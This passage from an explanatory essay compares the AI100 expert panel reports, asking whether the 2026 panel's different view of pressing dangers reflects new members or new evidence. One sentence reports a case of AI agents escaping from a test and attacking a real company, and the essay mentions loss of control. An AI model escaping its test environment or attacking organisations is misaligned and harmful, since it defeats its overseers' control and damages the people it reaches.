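Wooldridge's panel was franker than the first two about its own limits. It wrote that even five years earlier, few people had predicted the state of AI in 2026, and that the next five years should be just as surprising if the pace continues. The panel warned, "This report will be out of date by the time you read it." Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) summarizes the report by saying that AI "has outrun both expectations and governance".

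### The same questions with a different panel

The third report is easier to compare with the second than the second is with the first, because the task stayed largely the same. In 2021, according to Brown University, Peter Stone called the second report a "template for future study panels to emulate" and expected later panels to reconsider its questions. The 2026 panel did, including the question about pressing dangers, so a new mandate can't be the main reason for a different answer.

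The remaining possible explanations are the change in members and the change in evidence. A new chair and mostly new colleagues may well have changed the emphasis. Walsh served on both panels, but that overlap is too small to rule this out. New evidence is the more likely explanation, though, because the evidence changed far more between 2021 and 2026 than it had between the first two reports. In 2021 there was no known case of AI agents escaping from a test and attacking a real company. By 2026 there was one, and even a panel with the same members as in 2021 would have had to discuss it.

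The comparison is imperfect because AI100 changed other things too. Two "deep dives" replaced the two workshop questions, and the Standing Committee had a new chair. The word "pressing" also favours dangers that have started to happen, so a panel could give loss of control more space in 2026 without thinking it any graver than the 2021 panel did. The questions are more useful for tracking which dangers have arrived than for finding out whether experts have changed their minds about those that haven't.
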